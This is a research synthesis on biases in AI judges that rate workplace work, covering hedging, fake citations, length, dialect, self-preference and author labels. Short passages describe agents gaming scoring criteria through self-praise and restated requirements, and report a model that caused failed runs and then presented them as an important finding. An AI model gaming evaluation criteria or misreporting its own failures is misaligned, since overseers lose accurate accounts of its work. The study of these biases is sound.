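In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models score answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers with the same content averaged 2.61, about 20% lower. The models were also less likely to advance candidates who hedged.

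People may not share this preference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that human judges focused on whether an answer was correct and ignored how certain it sounded. That test used 100 questions and gave the judges reference answers, which an interviewer or manager rarely has. Kharchenko and colleagues note that interviewers often take hedging as a sign of uncertainty, so human interviewers might penalize it too.

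Hedges can be useful at work. An analyst who writes that sales will "probably" rise may describe the evidence more accurately than one who leaves the word out. An AI judge that penalizes every hedge would encourage employees to overstate what they know.

### Citations

The experiments described so far compared texts of equal quality. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether style could make a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. They gave the wrong answers confident wording, professional formatting or invented citations to researchers and institutions. The right answers had tentative wording in the confidence test and plain text in the other two. The table shows how often each judge chose the wrong answer.

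| Judge | Confident wording | Professional formatting | Invented citations | Invented citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 21.2% | 9.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6% | 4.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.2% | 8.8% | 49.0% | 25.2% |

These error rates include any mistakes the judges would have made without the added style. In the citation test, the invented citations probably caused most of Claude Opus 4.6's 21% error rate. The confidence test drew on the same collection of factual questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 99% of those right even though the wording favored the wrong answer. The wrong answers in the citation test also contained scholarly jargon, which may have contributed to the errors.

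Warning the judge about fake authority before it made its choice cut the errors by 40% to 56%. Asking it to review its decision afterward helped less. Claude Opus 4.6 often identified a citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its original choice to have been unbiased.

The test did not include human raters. An expert who knew the answer would presumably reject the wrong one, but a busy manager might also trust an official-looking citation. The AI judges couldn't look up the citations, so a judge with a search engine might do better.

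Confident wording and formatting rarely misled the judges here, although both had large effects when the competing texts had the same content. This suggests that these features matter most when quality is similar or hard to judge. The quality of many workplace reports is hard to judge because they have no single right answer.

### Fluent and complex prose

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote their papers in styles that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English. The native version had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences, and neither version contained grammatical errors. The AI reviewers scored the native version higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as they scored the non-native version higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The reviewers therefore did not seem to reward the non-native version's more uniform wording in itself, though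 a judge may favor text that is familiar to it for other reasons.

The result changed when the researchers told three AI reviewers to put substantial weight on linguistic style and presentation. GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An employer that adds "professional writing" to its scoring guide could therefore lead the judge to penalize second-language writers when it otherwise would not.

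Human reviewers may apply a similar penalty without being told to. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with preliminary evidence that people rated research abstracts lower when the English seemed non-native.

AI judges may also reward prose that is harder to read. Kousha and Thelwall found that, in many fields, complex language was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts' scores. A technician who explains a fault in plain English might therefore score lower than an AI agent that describes the same fault in complex language.

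### Flattery, self-praise and restated criteria

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery by rewriting chatbot answers to agree with and praise the person asking. Three AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for crowd workers. The closest workplace equivalent is a support representative who flatters customers. The experiment did not test flattery aimed at the judge itself.

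Work can also include self-praise. For example, a report might open with "This comprehensive analysis meets all five requirements", which also restates the scoring criteria. A researcher could isolate the effect by adding that sentence to a report, changing nothing else and comparing the scores. An AI agent with the scoring guide in its instructions could easily write such sentences, and so could an employee who has read the guide.

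There is less evidence on restating the criteria than on length or tone. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a possible safeguard, in which an AI judge scores a response from 1 to 10 and a second AI model checks any response that scores 7 or more. The second model is given the criteria and an example of a good response, and decides whether the response earned its score or gamed the criteria. This design shows that developers take the risk seriously, but not how many points restating a criterion adds.

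### Why AI-made work has these features

AI judges reward these features largely because of how companies train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people, or another AI model, which is better. They then train a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts those choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula and treating each score as the logarithm of the answer's strength.

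The language model then writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score high. Any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the data used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, human raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The raters may have chosen these answers for other reasons, such as better content, but a reward model can still learn to treat lists and jargon as signs of quality.

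The reward models did seem to exaggerate such signs. Across the rewritten answers, the reward models tended to choose answers with the added features (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly tended to avoid them (−0.12).

AI judges are usually language models trained in similar ways to the AI agents they rate, so an agent could plausibly learn to write in the style that a judge has learned to prefer, even if different companies made them. The rewriting experiments support both halves of this explanation, but they don't trace a particular agent's style and a particular judge's preference to the same training data.

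Further training can weaken some of these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was the worse one. On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers but by only 3.4 points for long ones, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. Few employers could do this, because they usually rent a judge from a software company and cannot retrain it.

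### Correcting for length and formatting

An employer can instead correct the ratings afterward. A style-controlled version of the Bradley-Terry model adds the differences in style between the two pieces of work:

Odds that A beats B = (a / b) × m^L × f^F

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, L is the difference in length and F is the difference in formatting, such as the number of extra headings. The multipliers m and f measure how much each unit of length or formatting changes the odds. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, which standard regression software can fit:

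ln(odds) = ln(a) − ln(b) + L × ln(m) + F × ln(f)

The software estimates the strengths and multipliers together. The ratio a / b then shows the remaining gap between A and B when their work has the same length and formatting. The operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between anonymous AI answers, described this kind of correction in 2024.

Suppose an AI judge makes 400 comparisons between an AI agent's market reports and Ben's, and picks the agent's report in 280 of them, or 70%. All the reports have the same formatting, but the agent's are often longer.

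| Length of the agent's report | Comparisons | Agent's wins | Win rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words longer than Ben's | 300 | 225 | 75% | 3.00 |
| Same as Ben's | 100 | 55 | 55% | 1.22 |
| All | 400 | 280 | 70% | 2.33 |

The extra 300 words multiply the agent's odds by 3.00 / 1.22, or about 2.45. With length held fixed, the agent's odds are 1.22, its win rate falls from 70% to 55%, and its lead over Ben shrinks from about 147 Elo points to 35. In this example the employer could look only at the reports of equal length, but in practice the difference in length varies from pair to pair, and the regression can use every pair.

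The correction assumes that length has no value of its own, which is often false. Suppose experts compare the same reports and agree with the judge when the lengths are equal. They also find some useful analysis in the agent's extra 300 words, which multiplies the agent's odds of winning by 1.5. The agent then deserves to win about 65% of the comparisons in which its report is longer and about 62% overall, which is less than the raw 70% but more than the corrected 55%.

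Soumik's shortened answers have the same problem. The complete answers were both longer and better, so a regression on those pairs alone would measure a sound preference for completeness as length bias.

The regression also needs some overlap in style between the agent's reports and Ben's. If the agent's reports are always 300 words longer, the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of who wrote the report. The regression corrects only for the features in the formula, so if the agent also writes more confidently than Ben, any reward for its tone remains in the 55%.

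*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that groups comparisons by features such as which answer is longer, then compares the judge's confidence in an answer with how often people chose it. The method lowers the judge's confidence in longer answers only when people prefer them less often than that confidence predicts, so it does not penalize length that people value. The employer must still pay people to judge a sample of the work, and the corrected judge will reproduce those people's biases.

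### A good style score can hide poor work

Weak work can receive high marks when an AI judge misses serious errors. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025) tested this with the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a case. Three AI systems took the exam, and the official examining committee marked their judgments. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

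| AI system that wrote the judgment | Style, committee | Style, GPT-4o | Substance, committee | Substance, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 8 | 23 | 82 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 77 |

Style was worth up to 10 points and substance up to 90, with 50 points needed to pass. GPT-4o's style scores were within a point of the committee's for two of the three judgments, but it gave all three far too many points for substance. Its totals were 85 to 90, enough to pass every judgment, compared with 8 to 37 from the committee.

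GPT-4o's largest errors were in scoring the use of legal provisions. It gave each of the three judgments 28 out of 30, while the committee gave them all 0 and criticized them for, among other things, misapplying provisions and citing nonexistent ones. GPT-4o's highest and lowest total scores were also only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

To the examiners, GPT-4.1's judgment looked at first like a professional legal document, and they noticed its flaws only on closer reading. But good style can't fully explain GPT-4o's high scores. The committee thought Bielik's judgment was badly written as well as wrong, yet GPT-4o gave it 77 points for substance. GPT-4o seems to have missed the errors whether or not good writing hid them.

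The study included only one AI judge, GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and three pieces of work. The judge did not mark any human candidates, so its generous marks are not evidence that it favors AI. The results do show why an employer shouldn't trust a judge's marks for substance just because its marks for style look right.

### Workers who lack the rewarded style

Some workers are less likely to produce the style that AI judges reward, and the most direct evidence concerns people writing in a second language. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on human-scored essays, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam. Human examiners had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.21 to 0.33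 points higher than speakers of East Asian languages on a five-point scale.

The difference affected which band the model chose. Among essays that the examiners had placed in the low band, the model put 52% of those by European-language speakers in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by East Asian-language speakers.

Part of this gap may reflect real differences in quality. The bands are broad, and a group with many high-scoring writers will probably have more writers near the top of each band. The examiners placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers' essays. The German speakers' medium-band essays may therefore have been slightly better, on average, than the Japanese speakers'. Gayed could not check this because the public data include only the bands.

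The papers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote have the opposite weakness. Both versions of each paper had the same content, but the non-native versions had no grammatical errors, so they were more polished than much real second-language writing. The two studies therefore don't show how much an AI judge would penalize an employee who expresses good ideas with imperfect grammar.

The language employees write in can also affect their ratings. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that AI judges' scores for identical content differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale depending on the language. English did not always benefit, and reward models gave it the lowest scores. By contrast, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that when judges compared two answers directly, most preferred the English one, whether or not it was correct. A multinational company could therefore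 change which employees benefit by switching from scoring each person's work separately to comparing it directly.

Several studies have also found bias against dialects. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models favored continuations in standard American English even when the text had begun in African American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions than text with the same meaning in standard American English. That test concerned housing, and neither study asked a model to score work. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites more relevant research that found reward models often disfavor texts in African American English. It is reasonable to infer from these results that AI judges would also penalize dialects in performance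 ratings, but none of the studies measured this.

The penalty for hedging could affect women more than men. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. This difference of 1.8 is small compared with those in the experiments, where the cautious and confident papers differed by almost 13. The studies may not have counted hedges in the same way, but the comparison suggests that the average effect on women's ratings would be much smaller than the effects in the experiments. An individual of either sex who hedges heavily could still be rated much lower.

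The argument that these judges disadvantage people with disabilities rests on inference. Someone with dyslexia may write less fluently, and someone who finds typing painful may write shorter reports with fewer headings. A judge that rewards fluency, length and formatting would give them lower ratings for work of equal substance. AI writing tools could narrow the gap if the employer allows everyone to use them.

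An AI judge that is given only the written record puts people whose work leaves little text at a disadvantage. A technician who repairs a machine might write only "replaced valve, tested, OK", while an AI agent that diagnoses a software fault can produce a detailed account of every step. Correcting for length can't recover information that nobody wrote down, so the employer would need other evidence, such as whether the machine broke down again.

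## When a model rates its own output

Some AI judges grade text written by the model they run on, as o1 did when it scored its own feedback on students' code. Such a judge may show self-preference, meaning it rates output from its own model or model family higher than the quality justifies. An AI-favoring bias, by contrast, benefits all AI agents, whatever model they run on.

Suppose experts give equal ratings to market reports by Ana, by an agent built on Model A and by an agent built on Model B. Model A also judges the reports. Here are three sets of scores it might give.

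| Ana | Agent on Model B | Agent on Model A | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | AI-favoring bias |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | Self-preference |
| 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | Both |

Without Model B's reports, the three rows would look identical, which is why the o1 study could not tell the two biases apart.

The difference between self-preference and a general bias toward AI-made work matters in workplaces because an employer may use one supplier's model to rate work, run its agents and help employees write. Self-preference would then raise the ratings of those agents, and of employees who draft with the company's chatbot, relative to colleagues who use another tool. Using another developer's model to rate work might solve that problem, but it would not remove a general bias toward AI-made work.

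### The resume experiment

The most detailed evidence from employment concerns hiring, not performance reviews. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 resumes that people in 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools became common. They studied only the executive summaries, in which candidates describe themselves in a median of 50 words.

The team removed the summary from each resume, gave a language model the rest and asked it to write a new one. To limit the effect of length, the team set a word range based on the middle half of the human summaries, which ran from 32 to 84 words. It then gave the same model both summaries in random order, without the rest of the resume, and asked it to choose the stronger. The team tested nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all since overtaken by newer models.

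The simplest measure is a difference between two selection rates:

Raw gap = P(judge picks a summary, if its own model wrote it) − P(judge picks a summary, if a person wrote it)

Each choice has two options, so the two rates add up to 100%. A gap of 82 points means the judge picked its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Eight of the nine models had raw gaps in their own favor, ranging from 26 to 98 points.

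A raw gap could be deserved, because the model may write better summaries. Xu and colleagues therefore also used a fairness standard called equal opportunity, which compares how often the judge recognizes good work from each source:

Equal-opportunity gap = P(judge picks a summary, if its own model wrote it and it is better) − P(judge picks a summary, if a person wrote it and it is better)

Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by the model and one by a person, and prefer the model's in 60 pairs and the person's in 40. A judge that agrees with the raters on 57 of the 60 (95%) but only 10 of the 40 (25%) has a gap of 70 percentage points. A judge that misses a quarter of the better summaries from each source has a gap of zero.

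Xu and colleagues estimated this gap with a regression that adjusted for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, pronoun use and similarity to the rest of the resume. The five larger models they highlight had gaps of 67 to 82 points. The gap was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 11.6 for Llama 3.2 3B. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did not favor its own summaries.

These adjustments are a crude substitute for judging quality, since counting pronouns can't show whether a summary is convincing. The team also recruited 18 crowd workers to compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. Three workers judged 30 pairs each for every combination of writers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even where the workers preferred the human one. This is better evidence of bias than the regression, but it lacks an expert baseline because crowd workers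 are not recruiters.

The rewrites may also have changed the content. The model never saw the human summary, so it could include achievements from the resume that the candidate's summary had left out. Some human summaries said very little, and the shortest was three words long. A judge that preferred the model's version might have been responding to the extra facts.

Xu and colleagues addressed this by having the models polish the human summaries instead, with instructions to preserve the candidate's experience and qualifications. The gaps were generally smaller but still exceeded 90 points for some models, so added facts probably don't explain most of the effect. But the models were also told to improve clarity and wording, so the polished versions may have deserved some of the preference.

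### The judge's own text or any AI text

The 67-to-82-point gaps come from comparisons with human writing, so they could reflect either bias. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues had three judges each compare its own summaries with other models' summaries. The table shows the raw gap in points, where a positive number means the judge favored its own summary.

| Judge | Against GPT-4o | Against DeepSeek-V3 | Against Llama 3.3 70B |
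|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | n/a | −39 | +45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +28 | n/a | +69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.6 | −6.7 | n/a |

All three judges preferred DeepSeek's summaries to those of its rivals. GPT-4o preferred them to its own by 39 points, while DeepSeek preferred them to GPT-4o's by 28, so DeepSeek's preference seems to reflect criteria that the two models share. Shared criteria are a harder explanation for DeepSeek's 69-point preference for its own summaries over Llama's, because Llama showed almost no preference between the two.

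After the regression adjustments, DeepSeek favored its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's, which means it would pick its own about 56% to 58% of the time. GPT-4o still favored DeepSeek's summaries, and Llama showed little preference either way. In the comparison based on crowd workers' choices, only Llama favored itself significantly, by 13 points over GPT-4o, and that estimate comes from at most 90 human judgments.

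Most of the large gap between a model's ratings of its own output and its ratings of human writing therefore seems to come from a preference for AI-written text in general. For an employee, whether to use AI may matter much more than which AI tool to use.

Xu and colleagues also simulated how the bias could affect hiring. In each run, they entered five candidates from one occupation twice each, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own. The judge then shortlisted four of the ten resumes. The team repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. An unbiased judge would pick two resumes of each kind on average, but resumes with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work.

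Applicants in the simulation competed against copies of themselves. Differences in qualifications would settle some of the places in a real shortlist, so fewer would depend on writing style. The simulation also included no resumes written by a rival model, so it doesn't show that applicants would need the same model as the employer to gain an advantage.

### Why a model might favor its own text

One explanation is that models recognize their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other text better than chance. The models that did this best also favored their own text the most. The correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because something else, such as a distinctive style, could make a model both recognize its own text more easily and rate it higher.

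Another explanation is that models prefer predictable text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers summarize how well it predicted a passage with a number called perplexity:

Perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities of the words)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each word, so a three-word sentence with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. A model writes by choosing words to which it gives high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri proposed in 2024 that models acting as judges give higher ratings to text with low perplexity. If they are right, a judge can favor its own text without identifying who wrote it, and it should also favor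 a person or a rival model whose writing is predictable to it.

The judge and the writer may also be linked through training. Developers often train new models on text from other models, and a judge may then reward habits that the writer learned from the judge's own output. Researchers call this preference leakage. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes three such relationships: the judge and the model that wrote the training text are the same, one descends from the other, or both belong to one family. Most developers don't disclose their training sources, so an employer could buy its judge and its agent from different companies without knowing that the two are linked.

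Some evidence suggests that models favor others in the same family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and every judge favored its own output to some degree. Among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, nine of the 12 scores for how one model rated another were also favorable. Twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so this result on its own is suggestive but not conclusive.

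### How much self-preference is a measurement error

Early studies that simply counted how often a judge picked its own answer would have recorded a deserved preference as bias.

Uncertainty can produce a similar error, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). The questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard ones, and the model will also struggle to judge other answers to them. If it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, it may simply be unable to tell which is correct.

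The remedy is to replace the judge's answer with a comparable one from another model, so that the judge has no output of its own to prefer. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one in 30% of cases, and another model's equally wrong answer in 27%, only 3 of the 30 percentage points can be self-preference. When the researchers applied this control to reproductions of four well-known papers, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The judges showed no bias or a bias against themselves in 44% of the experiments, while some self-preference remained in others.

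A study from KAIST, a South Korean university, removed writing style from the comparison by having models select story ingredients instead of writing prose. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as events and characters. Each model chose 20 that would work well in one story and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections.

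In 50.7% of cases, a simple classifier could still identify which of the ten models had made a selection, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored every selection three times on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence, how well the ingredients depended on each other and whether the story would be worth telling. They were not told who had made each selection.

Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.86. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so the high scores it gave them were not necessarily biased. Two models, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored their own selections significantly lower than others'.

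To separate bias from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the following form:

Score = overall average + self effect + judge's generosity + quality of the selecting model + quality of the selection + random error

The self effect is the number of extra points a judge gives its own selections beyond what the other terms explain. Across all ten judges, it was 0.18 points and statistically significant. It fell to 0.003 when the team excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave one of two neighboring scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each question.

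Bunched scores can create a false self effect as well as a false excess gap. A judge that gives almost everything a 6 appears to favor itself if other judges give its selections a 4.

Excluding judges after seeing their scores can mislead, so the team also analyzed all ten and let the self effect differ between judges. The average effect was again not significant, but individual effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the question. An employer normally uses one judge, which may still be biased even if the average across ten is near zero.

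Chae and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model should have found its own pattern of choices familiar. But every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so the judges could not respond to familiar wording. At work, agents write in their own words, so self-preference could still arise from their style.

### Telling the judge that the work is its own

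Chae and colleagues then tested for a label effect, a change in score caused only by what the judge is told about who did the work. They used 400 pairs of selections. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had rated the two almost equally. The prompt described each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each label was true for half of the ratings.

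Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's. The selection's actual source had no significant effect on the score.

| Actual source | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own than to work labeled as another model's. Compared with their scores without a label, six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the former, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the latter. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both, but more for work labeled as another model's.

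The effect was smaller for research proposals, which are closer to office work. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and a separate model rewrote them in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, or 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story selections. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12 points.

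These labels can arise by accident. Software may ask an agent to write a report and then, in the same conversation, to rate "your draft" before sending it on. If the employer compares that rating with the same model's rating of an employee's report, the agent may have an advantage that comes only from the wording of the prompt.

### Newer and more capable judges

If judges favor their own work only because they can't assess quality well, better models should be fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this with 20 models and 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The team treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

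Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and the team counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times. The team also measured how often the model picked a designated answer when both answers came from other models:

Self-preference = rate of picking its own answer − rate of picking a designated answer by another model

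LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −22.9 points, which means it favored other models' answers. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

Yang and colleagues report that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. DeepSeek-V3 was nearly neutral at 2.4 points, while its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, favored itself by 22.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a capable model, was biased against itself.

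Llama 3.3 70B favored other models' answers by 15.1 points in this test, although it had strongly preferred its own resume summaries to human ones. The tasks differed, but this result fits the view that its resume preference was mainly for AI-written text in general.

The method has two weaknesses. AI judges decided which answers were equally good, and their scores correlated at only 0.66 with each other. When three human experts checked pairs of answers, they agreed with the AI scores on whether the two were equally good in 79.8% of cases, though the team had deliberately chosen close cases.

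The comparison also doesn't fully remove the effect of a judge's style preferences, although Yang and colleagues designed it to do so. When neither answer is the judge's own, the team designates one without regard to style, so a judge that prefers long answers will pick the designated one no more often than the other on average. If that judge also writes long answers, it will pick its own more often and appear to favor itself, even if it would pick a long answer by anyone else just as often.

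*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical questions, used a better control for preferences the judges share. Eight models ranked one another's answers as well as their own, and the study compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of that answer. If every judge liked long answers, a long answer would do well with all of them and the comparison would show no bias.

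Every judge favored its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. They can't all have been right, because the ranks of eight answers must average 4.5. Uncertainty is also a poor explanation, because a judge that ranked answers at random would place its own near the middle on average. That would help a weak model but hurt a strong one, and the study found self-preference in judges whether their own answers ranked high or low.

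This result is hard to reconcile with the view that self-preference is almost entirely measurement error. It doesn't directly contradict the KAIST result, because the medical answers were prose and the story selections were not. Together, the two results suggest that wording contributes to self-preference. The medical study used other AI judges, not doctors, as its standard, so it can't show how far each ranking was from a correct one.

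A model might also overrate its own work because it doesn't notice its mistakes. Epoch AI's tests on tasks from its office include an example of how this could happen.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model worked without human help in its own workspace, with one attempt per task and about as much background as a new employee would get. The round tested how well the models did the work, not how they would rate it.

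Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, in a pilot experiment, set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. If the same model graded that report, it might well make the same mistake and give itself credit for the finding. A judge that shares an agent's blind spots can overrate the agent's work even if it doesn't recognize the work or find the style familiar.

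### Reducing self-preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on their resume judges. In the first, they told each judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the resume and to consider only the quality of the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference. The table gives the gap over human summaries in points, after adjusting for text features.

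| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Of the two remedies, the vote reduced the bias by 60% to 71%. The instruction reduced it by 62% for Llama but by only 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues conclude that both cut the bias by more than half, but for the instruction that is true only of Llama.

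The vote may also have made the judge less accurate. Suppose the two small models choose at random. Half the time they agree and settle the vote, and half the time they split and the large model's choice wins. This alone would cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41. If the large model were right 90% of the time, the vote would be right only 70% of the time. If both small models tended to pick whichever summary came first, they would agree more often and reduce the gap further.

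This is a realistic concern, because when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of two equally good answers, Llama 3.2 3B stuck with the same answer only about 1% of the time. An employer that tries a voting panel should check both whether the bias has fallen and whether the panel still recognizes better work.

Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, one criterion at a time, then choose the answer that won on most of them. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the models with a strong bias, and the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones.

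An employer can also avoid much of the problem by choosing a judge from a different developer than its agents and writing tools, and by removing phrases such as "your draft" from the judge's prompt. If its agents run on several developers' models, it can have several judges score all the work and discard each judge's scores for output from its own model family. An agent's report would then have one fewer score than an employee's, so the employer should compare the two using only the judges whose scores were kept for both. None of these steps would stop the judges from preferring AI-made work in general.

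## What happens when the judge is told who did the work

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI judge did not see the author's name. Workplace software often shows it, for example in a report's byline or the account name on a support ticket. When researchers tell AI judges who wrote a text, the preference for AI-made work often shrinks or becomes a preference for human work. They have tested this on literary passages, essays, health advice and research papers, but not in live performance reviews.

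### Literary passages with true and swapped labels

In *The human-authorship halo*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin tested how author labels affect judgments of writing style. They took 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a minor incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 then wrote its own version in each of the 30 styles, and 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage in each pair better matched the style. Some choices were made without author labels, some with true labels and some with swapped labels, which credited Queneau with GPT-4's passage.

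| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | AI models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. The passages were identical, so the labels caused these shifts. The participants were not literary experts, but their choices without labels offer a rough baseline: they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the models chose it 6 points less often without labels, 26 points less often with true labels and 9 points more often with swapped labels.

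Queneau's fame does not seem to explain the result. When Haverals and Martin retested the models using the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again using labels that credited "an award-winning AI" and an unnamed human, the shifts were about as large.

In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 passages and judged one another's work against Queneau's. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time. This fell to 39.9% with true labels and rose to 65.7% with swapped labels. The same judge chose differently under true and swapped labels in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons.

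The label affected the models' choices even when anyone could check whether a passage followed the rule. One style bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's passage used it nine times. The models chose that passage 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label, 18% of the time compared with 39%. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 40 choices, and language models are known to be bad at spotting individual letters.

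The models' explanations changed along with their choices. One model, given the true labels, praised Queneau's Cockney version for its commitment to the accent, while another, given swapped labels, called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". A manager who read only the second comment would see a complaint about clarity, with no sign that the label had influenced it. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) likewise reports that AI judges relied on cues in the prompt without acknowledging them.

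### The same document under different filenames

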